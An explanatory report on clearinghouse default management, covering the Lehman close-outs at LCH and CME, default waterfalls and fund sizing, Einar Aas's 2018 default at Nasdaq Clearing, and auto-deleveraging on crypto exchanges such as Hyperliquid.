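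International standards call for clearinghouses to rehearse their default procedures at least once a year. In a full drill, the clearinghouse invents a defaulter and a market crisis and runs the procedure from declaration to auction. Smaller exercises may test only porting or valuation. Some clearinghouses ask members to price hard-to-value contracts every day, even those they do not hold. CPMI-IOSCO warns that people may behave differently in a real crisis, so a successful drill can give false comfort. It also recommends rehearsing with large positions in little-traded contracts, because a default in them may be harder to manage.

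### When an auction fails

An auction fails if nobody bids or the bids are too low for the clearinghouse to accept. The clearinghouse can quickly ask firms what put them off and rerun the auction, perhaps with smaller packages, more bidders, a different hedge or more time. It can also sell the positions in the open market. As a last resort, some rulebooks allow it to force positions onto members or to cancel contracts held by firms on the other side (a tear-up). Either step restores a matched book without a willing buyer, at the expense of firms that met their obligations.

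Industry bodies have since agreed on common auction terms and best practice for operational details, in a joint paper of February 2021. They found it harder to agree on who should run the process. In December 2022, clearinghouses and the associations representing derivatives firms published separate papers on governance and the role of borrowed traders, according to ISDA, one of those associations. CPMI-IOSCO (2023) found that views had converged on several points and decided that no further guidance was needed at that stage.

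### Lehman's swaps at LCH

Lehman's portfolio at SwapClear had a notional value of $9 trillion, the amount used to calculate interest payments, not a sum anyone owed. It contained 66,390 trades in five currencies, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). When they joined, SwapClear's members had promised to lend staff, take part in auctions and take on a defaulter's risk. They had rehearsed the default procedure but never used it.

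Six traders from member banks started hedging at 9:40 on 15 September, 25 minutes after the declaration. They reviewed the risk every day and adjusted the hedges as prices moved. By 23 September LCH had dealt with 90% of the risk, according to *The Lehman Case*, an account by CCP Global, the clearinghouses' trade association. LCH then held five auctions among the members, one for each currency, from 24 September to 3 October, completing the close-out in 18 days.

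Lehman had posted initial margin of about $2 billion, and CCP Global says that LCH used 35% of it, roughly $700 million. LCH did not use the default fund. These figures come from LCH and its trade association, which both benefit from a favorable account, but de Terán also spoke to people at exchanges and brokers and found almost no criticism of LCH.

### Lehman's futures at CME

CME required about $2 billion in margin from Lehman's broker for its house positions (its own and its affiliates') and another $2 billion for its customers' positions, out of $95 billion for all members. CME thought the house positions were too large and complex to sell in the open market. On the weekend before the bankruptcy, it got Lehman's permission to show them to six firms, and by Monday morning five had bid. Every bid would have used up most of the margin behind the positions, and several would have used up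 all of it.

CME did not accept them. It told Lehman to find buyers itself and set no deadline. Lehman found one, Goldman Sachs, for its natural gas positions. On Wednesday CME learned that Barclays, which was buying much of Lehman's business, would take over customers' positions but not the house ones. It also learned that Lehman's brokerage was likely to file for bankruptcy on Friday. That evening it asked five firms to bid overnight on five baskets, and on Thursday 18 September it transferred the positions to the winners. Nobody bid for some small metals and agricultural positions, so CME sold those in the market on Friday.

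The buyers received collateral that Lehman had posted. Part of it covered what Lehman already owed on options it had sold, and the rest was the price of taking on the risk. Valukas gives the figures for each portfolio:

| Positions | Buyer | Paid for taking the risk | Margin requirement | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Goldman Sachs | $140 million | $129 million | 108% |
| Other energy | Barclays | $335 million | $261 million | 128% |
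| Interest rates | DRW Trading | $240 million | $130 million | 185% |
| Shares and indices | Goldman Sachs | $450 million | $737 million | 61% |
| Agricultural | DRW Trading | $57 million | $55 million | 103% |
| Foreign exchange | DRW Trading | $6 million | $11 million | 52% |
| Total | | $1,228 million | $1,324 million | 93% |

Valukas reports a net loss of close to $100 million over the margin requirements, but his figures add up to about $96 million less than those requirements. Four of the six portfolios cost more than their margin, and the low cost of selling the share positions made up the difference.

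Valukas considered whether Lehman's creditors could recover the money. Business Standard's *Lehman may have grounds to sue Goldman, Barclays* reported this part of his findings in 2010, after the court released buyers' names that it had kept secret. He thought Lehman had arguably received too little for what it gave up, but concluded that the evidence did not support a claim. CME was probably immune as the regulator of its own exchanges, federal commodities law probably blocked most suits, and bankruptcy law probably protected the transfers. Buyers might well have paid less, or stayed away, if a court could have undone the sale two years later.

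### Why CME's sale cost more

LCH used about a third of the margin on Lehman's swaps, and CME's sale used nearly all the margin on its futures and options. The table compares what CME's buyers received with the value of the positions at the previous close, or two days earlier for natural gas, so nearly all of CME's cost was a charge for taking on unhedged risk, not the result of falling prices. The interest rate positions are the closest comparison. CME's buyer took 185% of the margin for an unhedged basket it had priced overnight, while LCH had nine days to hedge before its first swap auction.

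Hedging cannot be the whole explanation, because LCH auctioned Lehman's exchange-traded positions in the first week without complicated hedges and still kept losses well within the margin it held. The bidders' obligations probably also mattered. SwapClear's members had to take part and could lose default fund money if the auctions went badly, whereas CME asked a handful of firms for offers, and those firms were free to set their own prices. CME's margin was also thinner in one respect, since its model typically covered the worst likely loss over only one trading day.

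Leaks may have played a part. CME's bidders saw Lehman's positions on Sunday and bid again on Wednesday night, so any of them could have traded on the information in between. *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges*, a 2010 blog post, raises the possibility that dealers traded against Lehman's positions. It also raises the possibility that Lehman held opposite positions at the two clearinghouses, so that the same price moves produced a gain at LCH and a loss at CME. Opposite positions could help explain LCH's low cost, but not the size of the discount at CME.

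The products differed too. LCH's swaps were a large but fairly uniform portfolio, probably with no client positions, because LCH only began clearing swaps for investors such as fund managers in December 2009 (LCH.Clearnet, 2010). CME had to place options and futures on products ranging from natural gas to share indices. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, though time and hedging look the most important.

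### What a close-out needs

Six traders could hedge 66,390 swaps in days because the contracts were similar enough for most of their risks to cancel. Most of Lehman's other derivatives were private contracts that no clearinghouse guaranteed. Lehman's administrators had to reconcile them, value each one and agree a net sum with every counterparty. CCP Global says this took several years and led to lawsuits over some counterparties' valuations.

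Those disputes were about price, which a clearinghouse has to know before it can hedge, judge a bid or decide that an auction has failed. It can get prices for heavily traded contracts from the market. For the rest it depends on valuations from its members, which is one reason to have them practise valuing contracts they do not own.

Closing out a defaulter's positions also requires rivals with enough capital, staff and willingness to take them on. LCH could count on such rivals in 2008 partly because it was the only clearinghouse for interest rate swaps. There are now several, and Sourbes points out in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management* that they have the same members. If a large bank failed today, several clearinghouses could ask the same few banks for traders, hedges and bids in the same week. CPMI-IOSCO suggested in 2020 that clearinghouses share their rosters of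 borrowed traders or cap the number of traders that any bank must lend. By February 2023 the industry had not started work on coordinating defaults across clearinghouses.

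## Paying the loss: the default waterfall

Closing out a defaulter's open positions leaves a loss to be paid. Lehman's margin at LCH covered the loss there with about two thirds left over, while the sale of its positions at CME used nearly all of its margin there. If the margin runs out, someone other than the defaulter has to pay. Clearinghouses decide in advance who that will be, since their members would be unlikely to agree during a crisis. The rulebook lists the available money and the order in which the clearinghouse will spend it, which is called the default waterfall.

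### The order of payment

Suppose a member defaults after posting $60 million of initial margin and paying $10 million into the default fund. The other members have paid $80 million into the same fund, and the clearinghouse has set aside $5 million of its own capital. The table shows how two possible losses would be divided among them, in millions of dollars.

| Source of money | Available | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 |
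|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's initial margin | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Defaulter's share of the default fund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other members' shares of the fund | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| Still unpaid | | 0 | 45 |

The clearinghouse covers the loss first with the defaulter's own money, then with a slice of its own capital, known in the industry as "skin in the game", and then with what the other members paid into the default fund. It does not touch the other members' margin, which has to stay in place against their own positions.

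A loss of $100 million therefore costs the other members $25 million. If they share that $25 million in proportion to their contributions, a member that had paid in $8 million loses $2.5 million, though a member that bid poorly in the auction may lose more. Members then have to refill the fund, so they soon face a demand for cash.

This can happen in calm markets and because of a small firm. In December 2013 a minor Korean broker defaulted after a trading error, and the surviving members of its clearinghouse lost more than $40 million refilling the fund, according to BIS's *CCP failures* (2018). (Central banks own BIS, the Bank for International Settlements.)

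### When the fund runs out

A loss of $200 million uses up the whole fund and leaves $45 million unpaid. The clearinghouse still owes that money to members whose contracts it guaranteed.

The clearinghouse next calls on the surviving members for more money. Rulebooks usually cap these calls so that members know the most they can lose. If the cap equals each member's original contribution, the clearinghouse can ask for up to $80 million, more than enough to cover the $45 million. But the money is still in the members' bank accounts, and the call reaches them just after a default large enough to wipe out the fund. For this reason the US does not let its most important clearinghouses count such promises towards the minimum resources they must hold. The members are mostly banks, which may be in trouble themselves. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), a BIS article, describes how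 banks and clearinghouses could destabilise each other. For instance, a call might push a weak bank into default, which would lead to another call.

Suppose the calls bring in only $30 million, leaving $15 million unpaid. The clearinghouse can then cut the payments due to members whose positions have gained value. Say it owes them $60 million of variation margin. It collects $60 million from the losing side as usual but pays out only $45 million, or 75 cents on the dollar. This tool is reliable because it needs no new money from anyone. The loss falls on whoever was on the winning side, including firms that were only hedging. An airline that bought oil futures needs its gain to pay for more expensive fuel, so a 25% cut leaves part of its fuel bill uncovered.

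Cutting gains raises cash, but the defaulter's positions may still be open and losing money. A tear-up stops those losses by cancelling contracts. In the oil example, the clearinghouse owed Alder 100,000 barrels and had only 20,000 coming in. It could cancel 80,000 barrels of Alder's contract and pay Alder its gain up to that day. The clearinghouse's loss would stop growing, but Alder would have to find new protection at a bad moment.

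If these tools fail, the state can take control of the clearinghouse, a step called resolution. The Swedish National Debt Office prepares a resolution plan every year for Nasdaq Clearing, the country's only clearinghouse. The latest applies from 18 June 2026, according to the office's *New resolution plan for central counterparties as of 18 June* (2026). Governments used to improvise, as in October 1987, when the Hong Kong Futures Guarantee Corporation defaulted and stayed closed for four days until the government put in HK$1 billion, according to BIS.

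### Sizing the fund

International standards require a clearinghouse to hold enough money to survive "extreme but plausible" market conditions. To calculate the amount, the clearinghouse applies hypothetical price shocks to each member's positions and subtracts the margin that member has posted from the resulting loss. The remainder is the member's stress loss. The clearinghouse must hold enough to cover the default of the one member ("cover 1") or two members ("cover 2") with the largest stress losses.

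Suppose the three largest stress losses are $70 million, $50 million and $40 million. Cover 1 requires $70 million and cover 2 requires $120 million. The EU's minimum for the fund itself is the greater of the largest stress loss and the sum of the second and third, so here it would be $90 million. The US requires its most important clearinghouses to meet cover 2 with money they have already collected.

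A shared fund is cheaper than higher margin. If each of these four members had to post enough margin to cover its own stress loss, they would need another $175 million between them. A fund of $90 million would cover the failure of any one of them, but not the failure of the two largest together, which would cost $120 million. A shared fund also makes careful members insure careless ones, which is its drawback.

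The "largest" member here is the one with the largest loss beyond its margin, which need not be a large firm. The result also depends on which shocks the clearinghouse considers plausible. In the worked case, the $200 million loss exceeded the defaulter's margin by $140 million, which was twice the largest stress loss in the example and more than even Cover 2 would have covered.

### Who has a reason to be careful

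Members may have to pay for each other's defaults, so they have a reason to want strict entry standards and adequate margin. They can rarely monitor each other directly because they do not see each other's positions, but they can press the clearinghouse to do it. EU law, for example, requires every clearinghouse to have a risk committee, on which members have seats.

But each member has mixed motives. A firm that contributed a tenth of the fund pays a tenth of any shared loss but keeps the whole benefit of lower margin on its own trades. *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*, by the derivatives analytics firm Clarus, argues that most members would not want margin so high that the clearinghouse never needed the fund, because clearing would cost more. A reader replied that members would much prefer higher margin, because they get margin back but lose any money taken from the fund. The reader is right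 about the accounting, but margin is a cost on every trading day, and a firm may go for years without losing money through the fund.

The clearinghouse's owners also have a conflict of interest, because they typically earn fees on trades and low margin attracts trades. If none of their money were at risk, they could set margin low, collect the fees and leave the members to bear the losses. Putting the clearinghouse's slice ahead of the members' shares makes its owners lose money first when margin turns out to be too low.

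A small slice achieves this only up to a point. Suppose the clearinghouse in the worked case had asked for $50 million of margin instead of $60 million. A loss of $100 million would still cost it $5 million, but would cost the other members $35 million instead of $25 million. Once the slice is used up, the members bear all further losses from margin that was set too low. With a slice of $20 million, the clearinghouse would lose $20 million at either level of margin, and the members would lose $15 million less. This is the main argument for larger slices. The default of a Norwegian power trader in 2018 is one of the few recent cases that bear on it.

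### Einar Aas's bet

Einar Aas had traded electricity for about 20 years and was one of Norway's largest taxpayers. He cleared his own trades as a member of Nasdaq Clearing. He was the only individual among the members of its commodity business, and the others were companies and public bodies. An individual trader would normally clear through a broker, which would call for margin and watch the account, so Aas had one less layer of supervision.

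He bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. Suppose Nordic power costs €40 per megawatt-hour and German power €50. A trader who buys Nordic futures and sells German ones gains if the gap falls from €10 to €6 and loses if it grows. If both prices rise or fall by the same amount, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other.

Nasdaq's margin model gave Aas a discount for this balance. It required enough margin on each position to cover 99.2% of recent two-day price moves, plus a 25% buffer, one of the EU's three measures to limit procyclical margin. It then halved the margin on the assumption that Nordic and German prices would continue to move together, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). The discount therefore depended on a stable gap between the two prices, but the main danger to Aas was that the gap would suddenly widen.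 Nasdaq also required no extra margin for the size of his position, which made up a large part of a shrinking market.

Nasdaq's tests gave little warning. Losses exceeded margin in only eight of the 46,065 observations in its energy contracts, by €286,000 at most. Clarus, which collected these figures from Nasdaq's public disclosures, also found that the largest actual exposure beyond any member's margin in the year to March 2018 was €9,000.

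On Monday 10 September 2018, the gap between Nordic and German power prices widened by 17 times as much as on a normal day. Heavy rain had lowered prices in the Nordic region, which depends on hydroelectric power, and more expensive carbon permits had raised them in Germany. Executives said Aas could not cover a shortfall of tens of millions of dollars, according to the NZ Herald. Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

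### The 114 million euro shortfall

Nasdaq invited four of the more than 200 participants in its commodity business to bid for the trader's risk. Clarus presumed that only those four were large enough to take it on at such short notice. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had posted. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million from its own capital, and the other €107 million came from the other members' contributions, using nearly two thirds of a €166 million fund.

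Nasdaq replaced its own contribution at once, according to GFMI, and asked members for €100 million to refill the fund. Members had two business days to pay or face default themselves, Nora Buli reported for Reuters. By the following Monday they had paid about 90%, and Nasdaq expected the rest that day. Nordic municipalities and municipally owned companies were among the members that had to pay, although they had no part in the bet.

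The waterfall also included a second slice of Nasdaq's own capital and a general fund covering all its clearing services. According to Nasdaq's March disclosures, commodity members had promised up to €133 million for a first default and as much again for later ones. In the same disclosures, Nasdaq estimated the largest stress loss at €94 million for one member and €116 million for two, so this single default had cost almost as much as it had estimated for two. The estimates were six months old, however, and Clarus thought a newer one would probably have been higher.

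The members got some of their money back, including about €20 million from Nasdaq. Nasdaq put their final losses at 250 to 350 million Swedish kronor, or roughly €25 to €35 million at January 2021 exchange rates. Some of the other money they recovered presumably came from Aas, who later reached settlements with his creditors. He had risked personal bankruptcy, and he said in 2018 that his position had been too big for the market's liquidity.

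BIS contrasts Aas's position with Lehman's swaps, a far larger but fairly balanced portfolio that LCH could hedge. Aas had one concentrated bet in a small market, where few firms could take the other side. His margin covered a two-day close-out, with no allowance for the extra time Nasdaq might need to sell a position of that size.

### The regulator's findings

In January 2021, Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, issued its decision on Nasdaq Clearing, *Warning and administrative fine*. The decision criticises the firm's conduct before and after the default, starting with its admission of members. Nasdaq set minimum capital requirements that depended only on the category of membership, and it didn't limit the exposure a member in any category could build up. It checked members' finances once a year, using their latest annual reports. It also required "suitable" organisation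 and "sufficient" competence without defining either. Until September 2019 it accepted private individuals as members, though its rules showed this only by not requiring members to be companies.

The decision also shows that Nasdaq had auctioned new contracts that mirrored Aas's positions, rather than selling the positions themselves, and had registered the new contracts in his account as a hedge. Nasdaq kept both the original positions and the hedge until June 2019, when it transferred them to a third party. EU rules allow a clearinghouse to hold derivatives as a hedge against a defaulter's positions, but only for as long as it needs to reduce its risk.

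Nasdaq argued that the hedge was perfect and that it was waiting for a good time to transfer the positions. The regulator disagreed for three reasons. The hedge and the positions differed in their underlying products and terms, so their values could drift apart. They paid out at different times, so Nasdaq might have had to cover temporary gaps with its own money. And Nasdaq's own margin model still produced a margin requirement for the combined positions, which it would not have done if they carried no risk. The regulator pointed out that Nasdaq had assumed it could close out most of the contracts in two to four days. It also objected to a press release of 12 September 2018 that described the portfolio as "closed out", because members would have understood this to mean that Nasdaq had sold it.

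A third set of findings concerned an error in the margin calculation. When Nordic electricity certificates changed currency from euros to kronor in 2015, Nasdaq failed to convert them in its model. On 26 November 2018 its margin calls were about €50 million too low in total, and about €42 million too low for one member. Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified two days after announcing the decision that it had not established a link between this error and Aas's default, although some news reports had linked the two.

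The regulator gave Nasdaq a warning and fined it 300 million kronor. Nasdaq appealed, arguing in part that the regulator had reviewed its entry requirements in 2014, 2015 and 2018 and found them acceptable. The regulator replied that those reviews were never final judgments. The appeal court, Kammarrätten i Stockholm (2022), upheld the warning and agreed that the breaches were serious, but considered the fine disproportionate and cut it to 250 million kronor. In October 2023, Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

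Finansinspektionen's separate *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) reports deficiencies in Nasdaq's margin calculation and in the size of its default fund, but Finansinspektionen closed the case because Nasdaq had a plan to correct them.

Nasdaq told Reuters that the default had shown room for improvement but "also showed that our system worked", as Buli reported. This is true in the narrow sense that the waterfall covered the whole loss and members refilled the fund within about a week. But the margin was too thin, largely because of Nasdaq's choices about the discount, the size of the position and whom to admit. Nasdaq lost €7 million through the waterfall for those choices, much less than the regulator's fine, which was about €25 million even after the reduction.

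### Paris, 1974

The BIS counts three clearinghouse failures in the 50 years to 2018: Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. All three cleared long-dated derivatives and failed when members missed margin calls after weeks of unusually volatile prices.

The best-documented clearinghouse failure is that of the Caisse de Liquidation, which cleared sugar futures in Paris. The price of sugar rose from 1,300 to 8,100 francs a ton in the year to November 1974, attracting many small investors who bet on further rises. When the price collapsed, many of them could not pay their margin calls. The largest member then failed, and so did the clearinghouse. It had no shared fund and no procedure for asking other members for money, so its shareholders bore the loss until their capital was gone.

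*The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2020) draws on the internal records of both the clearinghouse and the failed member. The 2017 working paper of the same title gives three causes of the failure. The investors were financially weak. The clearinghouse relied on initial margin alone and let one member's position grow too large, much as Nasdaq did 44 years later. Once the member was in trouble, the clearinghouse had a reason to gamble.

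Suppose a clearinghouse has $5 million of capital and no default fund, and closing out a defaulter today would cost it $30 million. If it waits a month, prices are equally likely to recover, leaving no loss, or to fall further, leaving a loss of $60 million. The expected loss is $30 million either way. If the clearinghouse closes out today, its owners lose their whole $5 million. If it waits, they have an even chance of losing nothing. The other members lose $25 million if it acts today and $27.5 million on average if it waits, because they bear $55 million of the $60 million loss if prices fall. Waiting therefore moves some of the expected loss from the owners to the members, which economists call risk-shifting.

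Bignon and Vuillemey found that these incentives aligned the Paris clearinghouse's interests with the defaulter's. It delayed selling the position, and private attempts to renegotiate the debts failed. They suggest that voting rights also matter. Producers who hedge with sugar futures need the clearinghouse to survive, while firms that trade for short-term profit have less to lose if it closes. Giving hedgers more influence might therefore discourage gambling even when the clearinghouse has little capital.

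### How much a clearinghouse should risk

Both cases support the argument for larger slices. In Paris the owners had too little to lose, and at Nasdaq they bore only €7 million of the €114 million loss. But neither shows that a larger slice would have led to better margin. Nasdaq might have made the same mistake with the correlation discount with €30 million of its own money at stake, because its tests gave it no reason for concern. BIS notes that the reasons for the missing charge on Aas's position are unclear and mentions competition between clearinghouses as a possible influence on margin. A larger slice would counter that influence but would not correct a bad model.

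There are also arguments against making the slice very large. Clearinghouses would probably raise fees to cover the cost of the extra capital. Members who expect the clearinghouse to absorb most losses have less reason to bid well in an auction. Bignon and Vuillemey themselves doubt that any realistic amount of capital could remove a clearinghouse's temptation to gamble, given the size of cleared markets.

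A second slice, placed behind the members' fund, may do more for the same money. Suppose the clearinghouse in the gambling example has a members' fund of $40 million and a second slice of $5 million behind it. If it closes out today at a loss of $30 million, the owners lose the first slice and the members lose $25 million. If it waits and the loss grows to $60 million, the owners lose both slices, or $10 million. The owners lose $5 million on average whether they wait or not, so the gamble no longer benefits them. Bignon and Vuillemey make a similar argument for several slices, but add that sharing losses among members weakens the protection a clearinghouse exists to provide, and leave the exact design to later research.

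Nasdaq already had a second slice in 2018. The Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed requiring one in the waterfall of British clearinghouses, which would have to hold half of the required amount after one year and all of it after two. In a letter to the chancellor, the Bank's governor described the increase as consistent with other major jurisdictions.

Responses to the consultation reflected who would pay. The World Federation of Exchanges (2025), whose members include clearinghouses, supported the two-year timetable but raised concerns about the second slice. UK Finance (2025), which speaks for the banks that are members of clearinghouses, welcomed many of the proposed changes and expected them to benefit its members, but warned against raising the cost of clearing, which its members would bear. The Bank planned to publish final rules no earlier than the middle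 of 2026.

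## Automatic liquidation in crypto markets

When Lehman and Aas defaulted, people made the important decisions, and the work took days or weeks. On crypto derivatives exchanges, software does most of the same work within minutes, at any hour, and often nobody knows who owns the failing account.

### Perpetual futures

A perpetual future is a futures contract that never expires. An ordinary future on oil or bitcoin ends up at the market price because it settles at that price when it expires. A perpetual relies instead on regular payments between buyers and sellers to stay near the market price. When a bitcoin perpetual trades above the price of bitcoin, buyers pay sellers, which discourages buying, and when it trades below, sellers pay buyers.

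Traders use perpetuals largely for leverage, which lets them hold positions larger than the money they put up. Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a mathematical study of how these markets handle defaults, puts the maximum leverage at 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for share index futures at CME. Centralised crypto exchanges such as Binance processed about $58.5 trillion of perpetuals in 2024.

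Traders usually deal with the exchange directly, and the exchange also does the work of a clearinghouse. Hyperliquid, which runs on a blockchain, accepts deposits from anyone with a crypto wallet without requiring a name. It cannot check a trader's capital, as NSCC does with its members, or pursue the trader for a debt. It can rely only on the collateral in the account, so its software tries to close positions before that collateral runs out.

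### From maintenance margin to auto-deleveraging

Suppose a trader called Gorse deposits $1,000 and buys perpetuals on 0.1 bitcoin at $100,000 a coin. The position is worth $10,000, so Gorse has ten times leverage. A trader called Hazel has sold perpetuals on 0.1 bitcoin at the same price, also with a deposit of $1,000. Every $1,000 fall in the price of bitcoin moves $100 from Gorse to Hazel.

The exchange lets Gorse keep the position as long as at least $100 of the deposit, the maintenance margin, remains. When the price falls to $91,000, Gorse has lost $900 and only that minimum is left. The software then starts selling the position, without asking for more money and without anyone declaring a default. It needs to finish before the price reaches $90,000, where the deposit runs out. The table shows what each party gains or loses in three outcomes.

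| Outcome | Gorse | Insurance fund | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sells at $90,600 | −$1,000 | +$60 | +$940 |
| Software sells at $88,000 and the fund pays | −$1,000 | −$200 | +$1,200 |
| Price is $88,000 and the fund is empty | −$1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |

A sale at $90,600 leaves $60 of the deposit, which exchanges often add to an insurance fund. Trading and liquidation fees also go into the fund, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). If the price falls too fast or there are too few buyers, the software may only be able to sell at $88,000. Gorse's loss then exceeds the deposit by $200, which the fund pays.

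If the fund is empty, the exchange closes Gorse's and Hazel's positions against each other at $90,000, a step called auto-deleveraging. Hazel receives Gorse's $1,000 but forgoes $200 of profit. Auto-deleveraging restores a matched book, but like a clearinghouse's tear-up, it can end a hedge just when its owner needs it.

A clearinghouse normally takes that step only after using the default fund and calling for more money. Crypto exchanges generally have no such layers. Reverre's *Trading with confidence* describes a leading exchange with about $200 million in its fund and tens of billions of dollars in open positions. The fund was in bitcoin, so a 30% fall in bitcoin's price would also have cut the fund's value by 30%. Reverre was writing for LCH, which sells a rival clearing service for crypto derivatives, but the objection to holding the fund in bitcoin is sound.

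### Whose positions to close

Hazel was the only profitable trader in the example, but a real exchange has thousands and must choose whose positions to close. The crypto exchange Huobi introduced auto-deleveraging in 2015, according to Chitra, and by 2016 its competitor BitMEX was ranking traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage. The exchange closes positions from the top of the ranking down until it has covered the shortfall. According to *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (2026), BitMEX had to do this in March 2017, when bitcoin fell by roughly 30% in five minutes and exhausted the exchange's fund. Exchanges with well over 95% of trading volume still use the BitMEX ranking.

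The queue can treat similar traders very differently. Suppose Hazel and another trader, Ivy, each have a profit of $1,000, but Hazel has ten times leverage and Ivy has nine. If the exchange needs $1,000, it takes all of Hazel's profit and none of Ivy's. Under a pro-rata rule, which a few smaller exchanges use, each would lose $500.

Chitra sets three conditions for a fair rule. If one trader has a larger profit than another before the rule is applied, that trader should still have the larger profit afterwards. If every position and loss doubled, everyone's share of the burden should stay the same. And nobody should gain by splitting a position among several accounts, which matters when accounts are anonymous. Under mild mathematical assumptions, only the pro-rata rule meets all three.

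The drawback of pro-rata closing is that it does not remove the riskiest positions first. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead frames the choice of positions as minimising the exchange's risk. Such a rule protects the exchange better if prices keep moving, but *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* notes that it may concentrate the burden on a few traders. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a pro-rata rule shares out a loss that has already happened, while a risk-based rule is meant to prevent further losses.

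Chitra also proves that no rule can fully secure the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders at once. An exchange can restore its solvency fastest by taking large sums from the biggest winners, but they are often the customers who pay the most fees. As an exchange grows, the share of profit that its biggest winner is guaranteed to keep tends towards zero. Losing traders have a reason to take more risk, because winners cover part of their losses.

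### 10 and 11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on China, and crypto prices fell sharply. Within 24 hours exchanges had closed $19.1 billion of leveraged positions, and bitcoin had lost more than 10%, according to Reverre. Better Markets (2025), a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, gives a similar total, which it calls "reported (but unconfirmed)", and says 1.6 million traders were affected. Outsiders can't easily check the total because Binance no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) points out.

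The forced sales exhausted insurance funds, and several exchanges turned to auto-deleveraging at about the same time. Hyperliquid used it to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Its public records show 34,983 closures across 19,337 wallets and 162 contracts.

Using those records, Chitra estimates that failed accounts owed about $100.1 million more than they held. He then compared what profitable traders received with what they would have had without auto-deleveraging, and found that Hyperliquid had taken between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more than it needed. These figures depend heavily on definitions. An earlier version of his paper measured losses against traders' whole accounts. He changed this after critics pointed out that auto-deleveraging should count only against profits. He suspects that Binance also took far more than it needed, but the evidence is much weaker because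 Binance does not publish records of individual accounts.

Leveraged buyers lost their deposits, and traders who had correctly bet on a fall lost part of their gains. Exchanges closed the profitable positions of some traders who had used little leverage, and some of the traders affected by such closures threatened to sue. Hyperliquid may also have lost business. At the end of November, the value of open positions there was still nearly 50% lower than before the crash, while Binance had recovered. Many traders blamed Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging, though the timing alone does not prove them right.

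Forced sales can also cause more forced sales, because each one pushes the price down towards the level at which the next trader is liquidated. Suppose every dollar of forced sales triggers another n dollars on average. An initial $100 million then grows to $100 million ÷ (1 − n), which is $200 million if n is 0.5 and $1 billion if n is 0.9. If n reaches 1, the sales continue until no leveraged accounts are left. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the October cascade as "subcritical", meaning n was below 1. On that evidence, forced sales made the fall worse but could not have kept it going alone. The study's trading log begins in May 2025, so it covers only this one major cascade.

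An exchange that wanted to raise margin before the October 2025 cascade would have had little evidence to act on. The same study found that in five of seven large cascades since 2022, price movements showed a pattern that researchers treat as a possible warning sign, but October 2025 was one of the two exceptions.

### The JELLY episode

When Hyperliquid cannot sell a failing position in the market, a vault called HLP can take it over. Depositors fund the vault and share its gains and losses. On 12 March 2025 the vault lost about $4 million in the liquidation of a single $271 million position in the cryptocurrency ether, held with 50 times leverage, according to Dune.

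Two weeks later a trader left the vault with a much worse position. According to Blockworks' *A memecoin short squeeze pushed Hyperliquid to the brink*, the trader bet $8 million on a fall in JELLYJELLY, a small joke cryptocurrency, and then drove its price up. When the bet lost its margin, the vault took it over, and the rising price pushed the vault's paper loss above $10 million. The trader had more than one account and at one point was showing a profit of $8.2 million, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025). Anyone who can open accounts anonymously can bet both ways, abandon the losing account and keep the winnings from the other.

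Hyperliquid's software had followed its rules, but the validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions on Hyperliquid's blockchain, then overrode it. They voted to delist the contract and replaced its official price with $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened its bet. Hyperliquid closed everyone's positions. The vault, which was responsible for 392 million tokens, made $703,000. At the closing price of $0.037555, it would have done about $11 million worse.

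The override stopped an apparent manipulation, but it hurt everyone who had bet on a rise, including traders who may not have been involved. The foundation that supports Hyperliquid later refunded them as if their positions had settled at the closing price, according to The Defiant's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*. The validators' price also turned the vault's loss into a profit, which makes the override hard to defend as a neutral correction. CME's emergency powers, by contrast, came with a vote and a right to ask for a hearing.

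Hyperliquid then moved delisting decisions onto its blockchain. Validators vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency staked with them, and the software removes a contract once enough of them agree. AMBCrypto reports that the foundation tested the system on 29 March with four of its own validators, while a fifth abstained. This makes the decision visible, but the foundation still runs several of the validators that make it. Chitra sees some value in this degree of central control, because a fully decentralised exchange could hardly have responded.

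### FTX's proposal to the US regulator

Three years before the JELLY episode, FTX, then a large crypto exchange, wanted to bring automatic liquidation to regulated US markets. Its US clearinghouse, LedgerX, already dealt directly with the public but accepted only fully collateralised trades, in which customers deposit the most they could lose. FTX asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, to let it offer the same customers leverage. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order* sets out the procedure:

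1. Software would recalculate the margin in every account every 30 seconds, day and night.
2. If an account fell below its maintenance margin, the software would sell 10% of its positions at a time until the remaining margin was sufficient.
3. If the margin fell below a lower threshold, firms that had agreed in advance would take over the remaining positions and receive what was left of the margin.
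4. FTX would cover further losses from a $250 million fund of its own money, and other customers would pay nothing.

The plan therefore replaced the auction with buyers arranged beforehand and put much more of the clearinghouse's own capital at risk than Nasdaq did in 2018. Customers would owe nothing beyond the margin they had already deposited.

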